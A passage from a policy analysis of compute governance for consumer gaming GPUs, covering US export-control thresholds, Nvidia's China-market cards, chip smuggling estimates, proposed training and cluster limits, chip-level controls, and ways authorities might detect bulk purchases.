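Neither exception applies if another rule requires a licence because of the customer or the intended use. One such use is building a supercomputer in China. The US definition of a supercomputer includes any system that does at least 200 × 10^15 FLOP/s of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 1,900 RTX 5090s reach that speed. An exporter who knew that the cards were going into such a system in China would need a licence, probably even for models that score below 4,800. But this rule depends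 on what the exporter knows, and a distributor who sells to dozens of shops usually doesn't know how the cards will be used.

### The cards Nvidia made for China

Nvidia has designed gaming cards to fall just below the limit. For the RTX 4090 D, it enabled 114 processing blocks instead of the RTX 4090's 128, which cut the TPP from 5,285 to 4,707. AI Business calls the card 5 per cent slower, but that figure is presumably for games, since peak matrix speed fell by 11 per cent.

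The RTX 5090 D, released in January 2025, has the same 170 blocks and 32 GB of memory as the RTX 5090. Nvidia lowered only its advertised AI speed, from 3,352 trillion operations a second to 2,375. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by 4 bits, gives a TPP of 4,750, which is 1 per cent below the limit.

In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090 D with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has only 24 GB of memory and 1,344 GB/s of bandwidth. The change probably has to do with the H20, a data-centre chip for China with modest arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. The Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, and according to press reports, the new limit on memory bandwidth was 1,400 GB/s, which the original RTX 5090 D exceeded. The TPP test doesn't explain the change, because the two cards have the same AI speed.

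If the V2 also runs at half speed with 32-bit totals, it equals 0.15 of an H100 for training. Under the limit, a Chinese buyer would then need about 14,000 V2s to match 10,000 RTX 5090s, or roughly 40 per cent more cards.

### The rules in late 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the controls twice in 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some data-centre chips easier to sell to China. For chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, BIS now reviews each licence application instead of presuming that it will refuse. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, qualifies.

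The conditions are strict. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter can send China at most half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay any American order. An RTX 5090 is well within the speed limits, but an exporter could hardly have certified that its sales wouldn't delay American orders during the shortage of autumn 2026. The notification route doesn't cap quantity or require testing, so under the written rules a gaming card is still easier to export to China than an H200.

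The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries a "significant" amount of compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million.

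The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. It also equals about 1,790 RTX 5090s, which have the training speed of only 380 H100s because gaming cards have twice as much TPP for the same training speed. The buyer's 10,000 cards total 67 million TPP. Splitting them among twenty sites of 500 cards wouldn't help, since data centres that operate as one pooled resource count together. If § 740.8 still has its 2024 wording, the exceptions for gaming cards wouldn't help either, because they don't apply where an end-use rule like this one requires a licence. Cards with a TPP below 4,800, such as the RTX 5070 Ti, don't appear to fall under the new control.

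The November rule also requires licences for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where transactions that involve only preapproved companies are exempt. The licence requirement could affect ordinary trade in the RTX 5090, because the 2024 text of ACA doesn't cover the five newly added countries. But BIS amended the part of the regulations that contains the exceptions, so it may have extended ACA to those countries. A distributor in Singapore would need to check the current text.

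The test is still in force. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the technical limits for chips didn't change. The exceptions have probably survived too, since neither NAC nor ACA is on Holland & Knight's list of those that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed. The BIS *License exceptions* page still explained how to file a NAC notification in August.

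Some details may still differ from the 2024 text. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* reports that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revised both exceptions. BIS never enforced that rule, which would have required licences worldwide, and repealed most of it in November.

For the buyer of 10,000 RTX 5090s, the requirements depend mainly on location and ownership:

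| Buyer | Likely requirement |
|---|---|
| In the United States, cards staying there | No export licence |
| British company in the United Kingdom, not serving Chinese firms | No export licence |
| Chinese company in China | Notification, or a licence if the exporter knows about the cluster |
| Local company in Malaysia | Licence, unless an exception now applies |
| Data centre anywhere outside the US that rents more than about 1,790 of the cards to Chinese companies | Licence |

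China has also imposed limits. After the US lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. That September, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a version for the Chinese market of the professional card that shares the RTX 5090's chip design. Neither is a gaming card, but the companies that could afford hundreds of thousands of gaming cards are under pressure to buy Chinese hardware, and stockpiling that many would go against the policy.

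### The IAPS scenarios

The 2024 IAPS study uses three scenarios to simulate the stockpile Chinese actors would build if they tried to acquire as many high-end gaming cards as they could up to 2035.

| Scenario | What the stockpiler does | IAPS's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Imports cards legally while avoiding stricter controls | Likely if the controls on Chinese chip making mostly succeed and policy on gaming cards changes little |
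| Massive investment | Spends heavily on legal imports and keeps broad access to the market | Implausible, since BIS would probably react; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Has less access to legal imports and also turns to illicit trade | Better policy and enforcement could cut the stockpile to about a third |

A well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. Such a stockpile could be used to copy GPT-4 quickly, and within five years it could match the training compute that IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. It would still provide about a fifth or less of the compute that China's own AI chips would provide. IAPS thinks China would have little reason to make the effort if it could produce enough of those chips and good software for them. China's incentive would also depend on how easily it could smuggle data-centre chips and rent compute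 abroad.

Two years later, buying these quantities still looks possible but much less attractive. A million RTX 5090s over ten years is 100,000 a year, or 4 to 22 per cent of annual production based on the sales shares used earlier. The million cards would have cost $2 billion at list price and $6.6 billion at November 2026 prices. If the graphics card market is smaller in 2028, as Peddie forecasts, the upper end of IAPS's range would also be harder to reach.

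The price advantage that IAPS assumed has disappeared for the RTX 5090 and shrunk for the smaller cards. That matters less to a buyer who can't get data-centre chips. But exporters can now apply for US licences to sell H200s to China, and one H200 is as fast at arithmetic as 4.7 RTX 5090s.

The claim about GPT-4 looks sound. A cluster of 100,000 RTX 5090s would match GPT-4's estimated training compute in 37 days at 30 per cent utilisation, or in about 100 days at the 11 per cent calculated earlier for a large model with Nvidia's standard driver. Both figures assume that the cluster would work as efficiently as one of 10,000 cards, which nobody has shown.

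Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. About 220,000 of these were H20s, so Chinese factories supplied at most about a million. IAPS's limit, a fifth of Chinese production, would be at most roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, or about 950,000 RTX 5090s. If Chinese production was near that maximum, a stockpile of several hundred thousand cards would have been within the limit even at 2025 levels. Several million would have exceeded it, although Chinese production may grow a great deal by 2035.

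IAPS also expected Chinese AI chips to be about as fast as high-end gaming cards, but Huawei's Ascend 910C runs at roughly 750 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, more than three times as fast as an RTX 5090 with 32-bit accumulation. A Chinese company that can buy the Ascend has less use for gaming cards than IAPS expected, though Huawei would have to produce enough Ascend chips.

### What IAPS recommended

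IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between gaming and data-centre chips for now and eventually replace it with a technical definition. Until then, IAPS said, BIS should monitor where the cards go and whether buyers use them for large AI jobs. IAPS also advised BIS to refuse the exception for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for such jobs, and to require exporters who use the exception to investigate their customers first.

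BIS should also refuse the exception for companies on its lists of restricted parties and for firms closely tied to them through ownership or partnership. Section 740.8 already excludes most of the listed companies, because it doesn't cover customers who need a licence under another rule. The change would mainly affect the associated firms, which are harder to identify.

IAPS asked Congress to make clear that BIS can and must restrict gaming cards if they threaten national security, and to raise the agency's budget from $191 million to the $223 million it had requested for 2025. It also recommended that chip makers withdraw warranties and support from suspected data-centre users in countries of concern, avoid distributors who are likely to supply data centres, and make gaming cards more technically distinct from data-centre cards. Losing the warranty would deter a cloud company more than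 a workshop that has already taken the card apart. Customer checks seem more useful because, as IAPS says, a handful of firms dominate the supply.

BIS could also adapt its January 2026 licence policy to notifications by capping the number of RTX 5090s that exporters send to China at half the number they sell in the United States. Gamers could still buy the cards under the exception, but a massive stockpile would be harder to build. The cap would not affect cards below the performance limit.

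### Gaming cards rebuilt for Chinese servers

The clearest evidence of large-scale use in China is from the winter of 2023–24. AI Business, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that factories were removing Nvidia chips from gaming cards and mounting them on new circuit boards. One factory took apart more than 4,000 cards in December, over four times as many as in November. The buyers were public enterprises and small AI labs that hadn't stockpiled data-centre chips before the controls. The RTX 4090 was among the most popular models.

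Nvidia told the newspaper that this "is not a viable way to create data center compute clusters for AI". Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, called the practice desperate and compared it to making art with a kitchen knife, which is possible but gives poor results.

Nvidia's statement is too strong for small clusters such as the 96 cards that trained *Puro-2B*, but more plausible for large models, because slow links hamper their training more. Nvidia also has an interest in the answer, because it benefits from the exception for gaming cards. The newspaper's sources claimed the RTX 4090 D was too weak to train language models, but it has 89 per cent of the RTX 4090's matrix speed, so it should be able to do the same jobs in slightly more time.

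The quantities were small. Four thousand RTX 4090s equal about 670 H100s. At December's pace, a factory would process 48,000 cards a year, equivalent to 8,000 H100s. There may have been many such factories, but nobody has published a total. December may also have been an unusual month, because the report describes a rush just after the controls were tightened in October 2023.

### Compared with smuggled data-centre chips

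Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of data-centre chips reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. Matching it with RTX 4090s would take almost 4 million cards, a year's output from 82 factories like the one in the press report. Matching the low estimate would still take a year's output from 36 such factories.

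Epoch made the estimate in two ways. Adding up publicly alleged cases gave nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and allowing for undetected cases and false allegations raised the median to 530,000. Multiplying the number of sellers in China by their probable sales gave 700,000. The final figure is a weighted combination of the two estimates.

The estimated total depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists find about 25 per cent of it, but considered 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90 per cent of the alleged compute. Most of the allegations haven't been proven in court.

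Two earlier estimates were lower than Epoch's but overlap with it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

Only a large error would reverse the comparison with gaming cards. If Epoch's low estimate were ten times too high, smuggling would still have brought in as much compute as 174,000 RTX 4090s. An official with limited staff who wants to reduce China's AI compute therefore has more to gain from tracing data-centre chips than gaming cards. But stricter enforcement on data-centre chips could push some buyers back to gaming cards, as the 2023 controls did.

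### Tighten the exception, keep it, or abandon chip controls?

The argument for tightening the exception is that a chip's usefulness for AI doesn't depend on how it is marketed. The RTX 5090 and the professional RTX PRO 6000 share a design, and workshops have already rebuilt gaming cards for use in servers. Better cards and training software could widen the gap the exception leaves in the controls.

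But closing the exception would affect only cards that score 4,800 or more. Nvidia has twice designed a card to fall just under that line, and the RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti are already below it. To cover the RTX 5070 Ti, BIS would have to lower the limit for gaming cards to about 2,800. Under the sales shares assumed earlier, about 13 million cards a year worldwide are RTX 5070 Tis or faster. Only some of them go to countries where the rule applies, but licensing those could still strain BIS, which expected its January policy on the H200 to bring just 100 extra licence applications a year. IAPS already considered the agency understaffed in 2024.

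Supporters of the distinction point out that nobody has found a good replacement. IAPS knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't work around. A definition based on NVLink or HBM would miss the L40, a data-centre card that has neither. One based on slow 32-bit accumulation would also miss it, because the L40 has the same restriction as GeForce cards. The drawback of the present test is that it relies on the maker's description of a product, and the maker profits from a favourable classification. For now the distinction does limited harm, because the cards it lets through are a small and increasingly expensive source of compute.

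Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) reject the whole approach in *Whack-a-Chip*, arguing that China obtains restricted chips despite the controls and that better software lets its companies do more with weaker ones. Their main example is Tencent, which used H20s, then legal to export, for its Hunyuan-Large model. In their view, these efficiency gains have eroded the lead the controls were meant to protect.

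Epoch's smuggling figures support the first half of this argument, since at the top of its range most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled. But they also suggest that the controls have had an effect. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's, China has only about 9 per cent of the world's compute, though other causes, including China's own import restrictions, may explain part of that. Smuggled H100s also sold for about twice the manufacturer's price, so even buyers who evaded the controls got less compute for their money. More efficient software also helps American companies, which can run it on far more chips.

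The Tencent example is also weaker evidence for gaming cards than it first appears. The H20 does only about 148 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, less than an RTX 5090, but it has 96 GB of memory, 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and the same 900 GB/s NVLink as an H100. Tencent's success with it is evidence that fast memory and links can make up for slow arithmetic. Gaming cards like the RTX 5090 have faster arithmetic than the H20 but slower memory and links.

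## Do registration thresholds and controls built into chips cover consumer cards?

Limits on training runs and clusters can cover gaming cards, because they are based on calculations, whatever chip performs them, but authorities have few ways to enforce them on cards sold in shops. The strictest proposed cluster limit would apply to anyone who keeps 38 RTX 5090s in one place, which would have cost about $251,000 in mid-November 2026. Controls built into a chip could in principle keep working after its sale, but most are still unfinished, and cards already in private hands would be largely unaffected.

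### Limits on training runs

A training threshold is the number of training FLOP above which a model's developer has extra duties. The EU AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets it at 10^26. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the European rule requires safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Californian law requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million.

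The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets much lower limits. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, and ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such a treaty.

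| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 RTX 5090s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 4.4 hours |
| Draft treaty, ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 44 hours |
| Draft treaty, ban on training | 10^24 | 18 days |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 6 months |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 5 years |

These times assume 30 per cent utilisation. At the 11 per cent calculated earlier for a large model with Nvidia's standard driver, the buyer would need about 16 months to reach the European threshold and almost 14 years to reach the Californian one. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would make it impractical for the buyer to reach as well.

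The treaty's lower limits would cover work that researchers have already done on gaming cards. *Puro-2B*, from Tsinghua, used about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model with only 2 billion parameters, so the training run would have needed approval. Training in 8-bit numbers would not have changed that, because the treaty counts an 8-bit operation as a full one.

Verification is the weak point of training thresholds. Existing rules rely on self-reporting, and Ansari finds no independent technical check on the reported figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. Cloud companies could provide one, since their billing records show who used which chips and for how long. In cooperative tests, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar data. But no cloud company keeps such records for someone who owns 10,000 gaming cards.

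Training thresholds also barely restrict small-scale fine-tuning or running a model. In the earlier example, fine-tuning a 31-billion-parameter model on one card took 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, about one five-thousandth of the treaty's lowest threshold.

### Limits on clusters

A cluster threshold applies before any training starts and gives inspectors something physical to look for. The United States had one from October 2023 until January 2025 under Executive Order 14110, which required reports on clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and met a minimum network speed. Ansari gives that speed as 100 gigabits a second and Rahman as 300, probably because Rahman describes the order together with the proposed rule for implementing it.

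The number of RTX 5090s needed to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second depends on the number format. With 32-bit totals, it takes about 477,000 cards, which would have cost $3.1 billion in mid-November 2026. With 16-bit totals, it takes 239,000 ($1.6 billion), and with 4-bit arithmetic, about 60,000 ($394 million). The buyer's 10,000 cards would have been well below the threshold in every format.

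The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is thousands of times lower. Any larger cluster would have to be in a facility declared to an international body and open to inspection. A cluster can exceed the limit in either of two ways:

- Its combined total processing performance (TPP), the score that US export rules also use, is above 253,184.
- Its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the same as 16 H100s.

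Thirty-eight RTX 5090s exceed the TPP limit, and the buyer's 10,000 cards total 265 times the limit. A 38-card cluster with five servers, networking and spares would have cost about $360,000 at November's card price, or $174,000 at the cards' list price.

The limit is stricter for GeForce cards than for H100s because TPP counts GeForce cards at their speed with 16-bit totals. Training usually uses 32-bit totals, and at that setting matching 16 H100s takes 76 RTX 5090s, which cost about $502,000. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s, just under the limit, would need about four years to reach it, even if each ran as fast as the cards in the Tsinghua run.

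### Who falls under a low threshold

Lowering the threshold leaves less compute undeclared but covers more people who have nothing to do with AI development. The table shows this using TPP and November's card price. The last two columns come from Scher and colleagues, who calculated the training times for H100s.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | RTX 5090s needed | Cost of the cards | Time for H100s at the threshold to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered all larger clusters |
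|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 236,000 | $1.6 billion | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 23,600 | $156 million | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,360 | $16 million | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 237 | $1.6 million | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 38 | $251,000 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 3 | $20,000 | 32 years | Never |

With a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, any number of owners could each keep more than 2,000 RTX 5090s without registering them. Scher and colleagues consider a threshold of 16 low enough to make a banned training run impractically slow. They expect even this limit to be hard to enforce, since clusters below about 100 H100-equivalents may be difficult to find. They also say the threshold may have to fall to 8, which 19 RTX 5090s would exceed.

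The limit was set at 16 H100s partly to spare hobbyists. Few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. A gamer with one or two cards would also stay under it, but a business could exceed it more easily. An animation studio may have dozens of fast cards in a rendering farm, a group of computers that calculates the frames of a film.

The draft treaty's definition of a cluster includes chips in the same place, chips in different machines with links faster than 25 gigabits a second, and chips that work together on one job. Read literally, it covers a gaming café with 71 PCs, each with an RTX 5080, or a distributor's pallet of 38 boxed RTX 5090s. The draft defines AI chips as those designed mainly for AI, but it lists GPUs among them and allows for other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. The negotiators could still exclude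 gaming cards, because the draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex.

As algorithms improve, the threshold would have to fall to limit ability just as tightly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop from 38 RTX 5090s to 13 after one year, and to a single card after little more than three. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they also want to restrict AI research. Rahman assumes that software would still improve by 50 per cent a year under such restrictions, in which case the threshold would reach one card after about nine years.

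### The case for exempting gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards because too few exist to build a large stockpile, bulk buying would be conspicuous, and recalling the cards already sold is impractical.

Whether there are too few cards depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Matching the 690,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's New Carlisle site would take about 3.3 million RTX 5090s, or a year and a half of production if the card makes up 5 per cent of graphics card sales. There are therefore too few cards for training frontier models, but enough to break the treaty's fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP. About 250 cards could reach that limit in two years at 30 per cent utilisation, and Nvidia's partners would ship nearly 9,000 times that many in a year at that share of sales.

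Aarne and Petrie accept this consequence. They want to govern the most capable models at any given time, rather than maintain a fixed limit forever. In their view, whoever has the most compute will have the strongest AI and can use it to defend against weaker systems. Someone who doubts that defence will keep up has less reason to accept the exemption.

The claim about conspicuous buying also depends on scale. Buying millions of cards would disrupt the market. Ten thousand cards bought over six months would be about 1 per cent of supply if the sales share is 5 per cent, or 4.5 per cent if it is 1 per cent. By the simple model used earlier, this would raise prices by 1 to 5 per cent. The price of the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States rose by 28 per cent in the first two weeks of September 2026, so nobody could have detected the buyer's effect from prices.

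The strongest argument is that cards already sold would be hard to recall. If RTX 5090s made up 5 per cent of sales, about 4 million were in private hands by September 2026. A large government could afford to buy them back, at a cost of $8 billion at list price or $26 billion at November's price. But no register shows where the cards are, and owners who wanted them for a hidden cluster would be the least likely to sell. A buyback of RTX 5090s would also leave every other fast card in circulation.

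Aarne and Petrie add that restricting new cards would achieve little while the old ones remain. Their argument is convincing for a small group that needs only a few cards, but less convincing for large stockpiles. If sales continue at the same rate, the number of RTX 5090s in private hands will double in under two years, and restrictions on new cards could prevent much of that growth.

They also suggest a cheaper alternative, encouraging makers to limit what consumer chips can do, as makers of games consoles already do. A small tax on cards that can run any software or have fast networking could provide the incentive. The US Air Force's PlayStation cluster is some evidence that such limits work, because its engineers could not use the newer, more restricted consoles. A similar lock on graphics cards would be more disruptive, because people also buy them for video editing, 3D design and science.

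### The case that cluster limits are losing their force

Low-communication training lets groups of chips work on one model over slow links, so a developer no longer needs all the hardware in one place. Ansari warns that if these methods keep improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Citing Kryś and colleagues, he adds that such a run has no central point where an authority could stop it. He also cites a stronger objection from the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing". Mueller argues that governments could control it only by controlling distributed computing in general, which is unrealistic.

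The published training runs are still far from evading a cluster threshold. Covenant-72B, the largest, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the amount the treaty would ban and a twentieth of the EU threshold. Each participant had at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s, with about 1,500 GB of memory, so every site would have exceeded the treaty's limit and had to be declared. Nobody has published a comparable run on gaming cards.

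Rahman concludes from a simulation that training spread across many small sites could exceed existing and proposed training thresholds without any site being large enough to require registration, though it would cost more than training in one data centre. The simulation covers only data-centre chips and extrapolates far beyond published experiments.

### Rahman's remedies and the memory of gaming cards

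Rahman's main technical remedy is a memory threshold of 1,280 GB alongside the compute threshold, so that a cluster has to register if it exceeds either. Memory limits how large a model one site can train on its own. He estimates that the limit would raise the cost of illicitly training a model with 10^25 FLOP by about half, and that developers would need roughly five times as many sites for the same quality. More sites require more staff and purchases, which makes discovery more likely.

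Rahman describes the draft treaty as counting only compute, but its published text already includes the same memory limit as his version. The difference is that the treaty counts all accelerator memory, while he counts only HBM. Gaming cards use GDDR, so in his version they add nothing to the memory total, although they still count towards the compute limit.

Counting GDDR makes almost no difference for the RTX 5090, because the compute limit already applies at 38 cards. It matters more for cards with a lot of memory relative to their speed.

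| Card | Number that exceeds the compute limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit if GDDR counts |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 5080 (16 GB) | 71 | 81 |
| RTX 5070 Ti (16 GB) | 91 | 81 |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 GB | 48 | 27 |
| RTX 3090 (24 GB) | 112 | 54 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) | 32 | 14 |

Counting GDDR memory would halve the number of RTX 3090s permitted and reduce the number of RTX PRO 6000s, Nvidia's professional cards, by more than half. It would also cover workshops that add memory to gaming cards.

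Counting GDDR toward Rahman's limit would burden the owners he wants to spare. He considers the limit a light burden because ordinary research workstations and rendering farms with GDDR would stay below it. If GDDR counted, an architecture firm with 14 RTX PRO 6000 workstations in one office would have to declare them or move them to a monitored facility. Regulators could reduce the burden by counting GDDR only in servers that hold several cards, a rule that would still cover most purpose-built clusters.

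Rahman's other remedies don't depend on the type of memory. He rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. He rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but much less effective against states, whose insiders are hard for a foreign programme to reach. He rates memory limits and short-notice inspections as moderately effective against both. These ratings are his own judgements, since nobody has tested the measures on hidden AI clusters.

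Whistleblower rewards would suit large gaming clusters well. Rahman models them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. A cluster of 10,000 gaming cards needs around 1,250 servers and perhaps ten technicians, as well as people to buy and install the hardware, and any of these people could report it. Rewards would be less useful against a cluster of 38 cards, which its owner might run alone.

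Inspections have a precedent in arms control. The United States and Russia conducted 18 a year at each other's nuclear sites between 2011 and 2022. Rahman notes that finding even one site of a distributed project can expose the rest. But inspectors need evidence to justify a visit, and a few servers in an office or private home produce little of it.

### Controls on each chip

An authority could track or restrict individual chips instead of counting clusters. Ansari assessed how close 20 hardware-related controls are to practical use. The table lists his ratings for four of them and the main difficulty of applying each to gaming cards.

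| Control | How it works | Readiness | Difficulty with gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Records each chip's owner from factory to disposal | Near-term | Millions of private owners and frequent resales |
| Location check | Times the chip's replies to trusted servers | Near-term in software | Reveals only a rough area |
| Time-limited licence | Slows or stops the chip unless an authority renews its permission | Needs research | Gamers would depend on a regulator to keep their PCs working |
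| Limit on links between chips | Allows fast connections only within an approved group | Speculative | The cards have no special link to restrict |

A registry would be easy to start, because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, but it would be harder to keep accurate. Aarne and Petrie propose random inspections to confirm that the registered owner still has a chip and isn't using it in an undeclared cluster. That is feasible for companies with large data centres, but inspecting gaming cards would mean visiting people's homes.

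Location checks measure how long a chip takes to answer a server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a certain time must be within a certain distance. In optical fibre, each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to about 100 km, so the method can show which country or region a card is in but not whether 38 cards share a room. It would therefore help more with export controls than with cluster thresholds. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

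A licence could make a card useless to someone the authority wants to stop. In one design Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. Another spreads 10,000 small off-switches across the chip. On an H100, these would take up less than 1 per cent of the transistors. The RTX 5090's chip is nearly as large as an H100's, so space is unlikely to be the obstacle on that card.

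A bigger obstacle is that owners keep their cards at home and can tamper with them. For treaties between states, Ansari recommends controls that leave evidence of tampering, because absolute protection is unrealistic. Such evidence is useful only if an inspector later examines the card. The Tsinghua team has already bypassed one software limit on gaming cards, using a modified driver to let RTX 5090s exchange data directly.

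Even if the designs succeed, controls built into chips would take years to become widespread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years until enough new chips are in use. If work had begun in early 2026, that would mean between about 2031 and 2034. Aarne and Petrie doubt the controls are worth developing for gaming cards, because most of the mechanisms they studied for preventing misuse suit these cards poorly.

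### How an authority could notice bulk purchases

Without a registry or chip-level controls, enforcement depends on noticing the purchases. Under the draft treaty, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, and in their commentary Scher and colleagues mention sales of more than one H100-equivalent. That threshold would cover anyone who buys three RTX 5090s if it applies to the total in one sale, but no gaming cards if it applies to the speed of each chip.

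The decision not to register every chip was based on the expectation that few H100-equivalents would remain outside declared clusters. That expectation is reasonable for data-centre chips, but not for gaming cards. Four million RTX 5090s equal about 840,000 H100s in training speed, and nearly all of these gaming cards are probably outside any facility that a government would ask owners to declare.

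Sales records are the most direct evidence. Nvidia knows which board makers buy its chips, the board makers know their distributors, and retailers know their customers. An authority that combined these records could look for new companies with large orders, or for many orders that share an address or means of payment. Such a search would also flag PC builders, universities, rendering studios and cryptocurrency miners, as well as resellers, who had good reason to stock up while prices were climbing in autumn 2026.

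The number of false alarms depends on the threshold. Suppose, for example, that 5 per cent of the 2.2 million RTX 5090s sold in a year go to customers who buy at least 38 cards, and that these customers average 200 each. The authorities would then have about 560 customers a year to check worldwide, which is manageable. Suppose another 5 per cent go to customers who buy between 3 and 37 cards and average five each. Lowering the threshold to three cards would add about 22,400 customers, nearly all of them harmless. The real distribution of purchases is unknown, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the work grows.

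The random checks on distributors that Aarne and Petrie suggest need less data. If the buyer acquired 10,000 of the year's 2.2 million cards, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them with a probability of 99 per cent:

1 − (1 − 10,000 ÷ 2,240,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.99

For someone with 38 cards, the probability is under 2 per cent. Even after finding one of the buyer's cards, the inspector would have to contact the recipient and ask where the card is now, because a sale to an intermediary can look like any other sale.

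Purchases of other equipment may be a better sign. Gamers don't buy eight-card servers or the network switches to connect them. The 10,000-card cluster needs 1,250 of these servers, and far fewer customers order them than order graphics cards. Most of those customers will still be legitimate, including AI start-ups and rendering companies, but an investigator could ask each one what the servers are for.

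Electricity use can confirm a suspicion about a large site. The buyer's cluster would draw 9.1 MW with cooling, but cryptocurrency mines, ordinary data centres and factories can draw as much, so someone would have to visit to tell which it was. Scher and colleagues expect power monitoring to help mainly with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 38-card cluster draws about 35 kW, roughly as much as 29 American homes, which would give an electricity company no reason to question it.

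For clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues put more trust in police methods such as sting operations and monitoring of the black market. Both can miss second-hand sales of gaming cards, which are legal. Authorities would have to find a cluster built from used cards mainly through its servers, power supply and staff.
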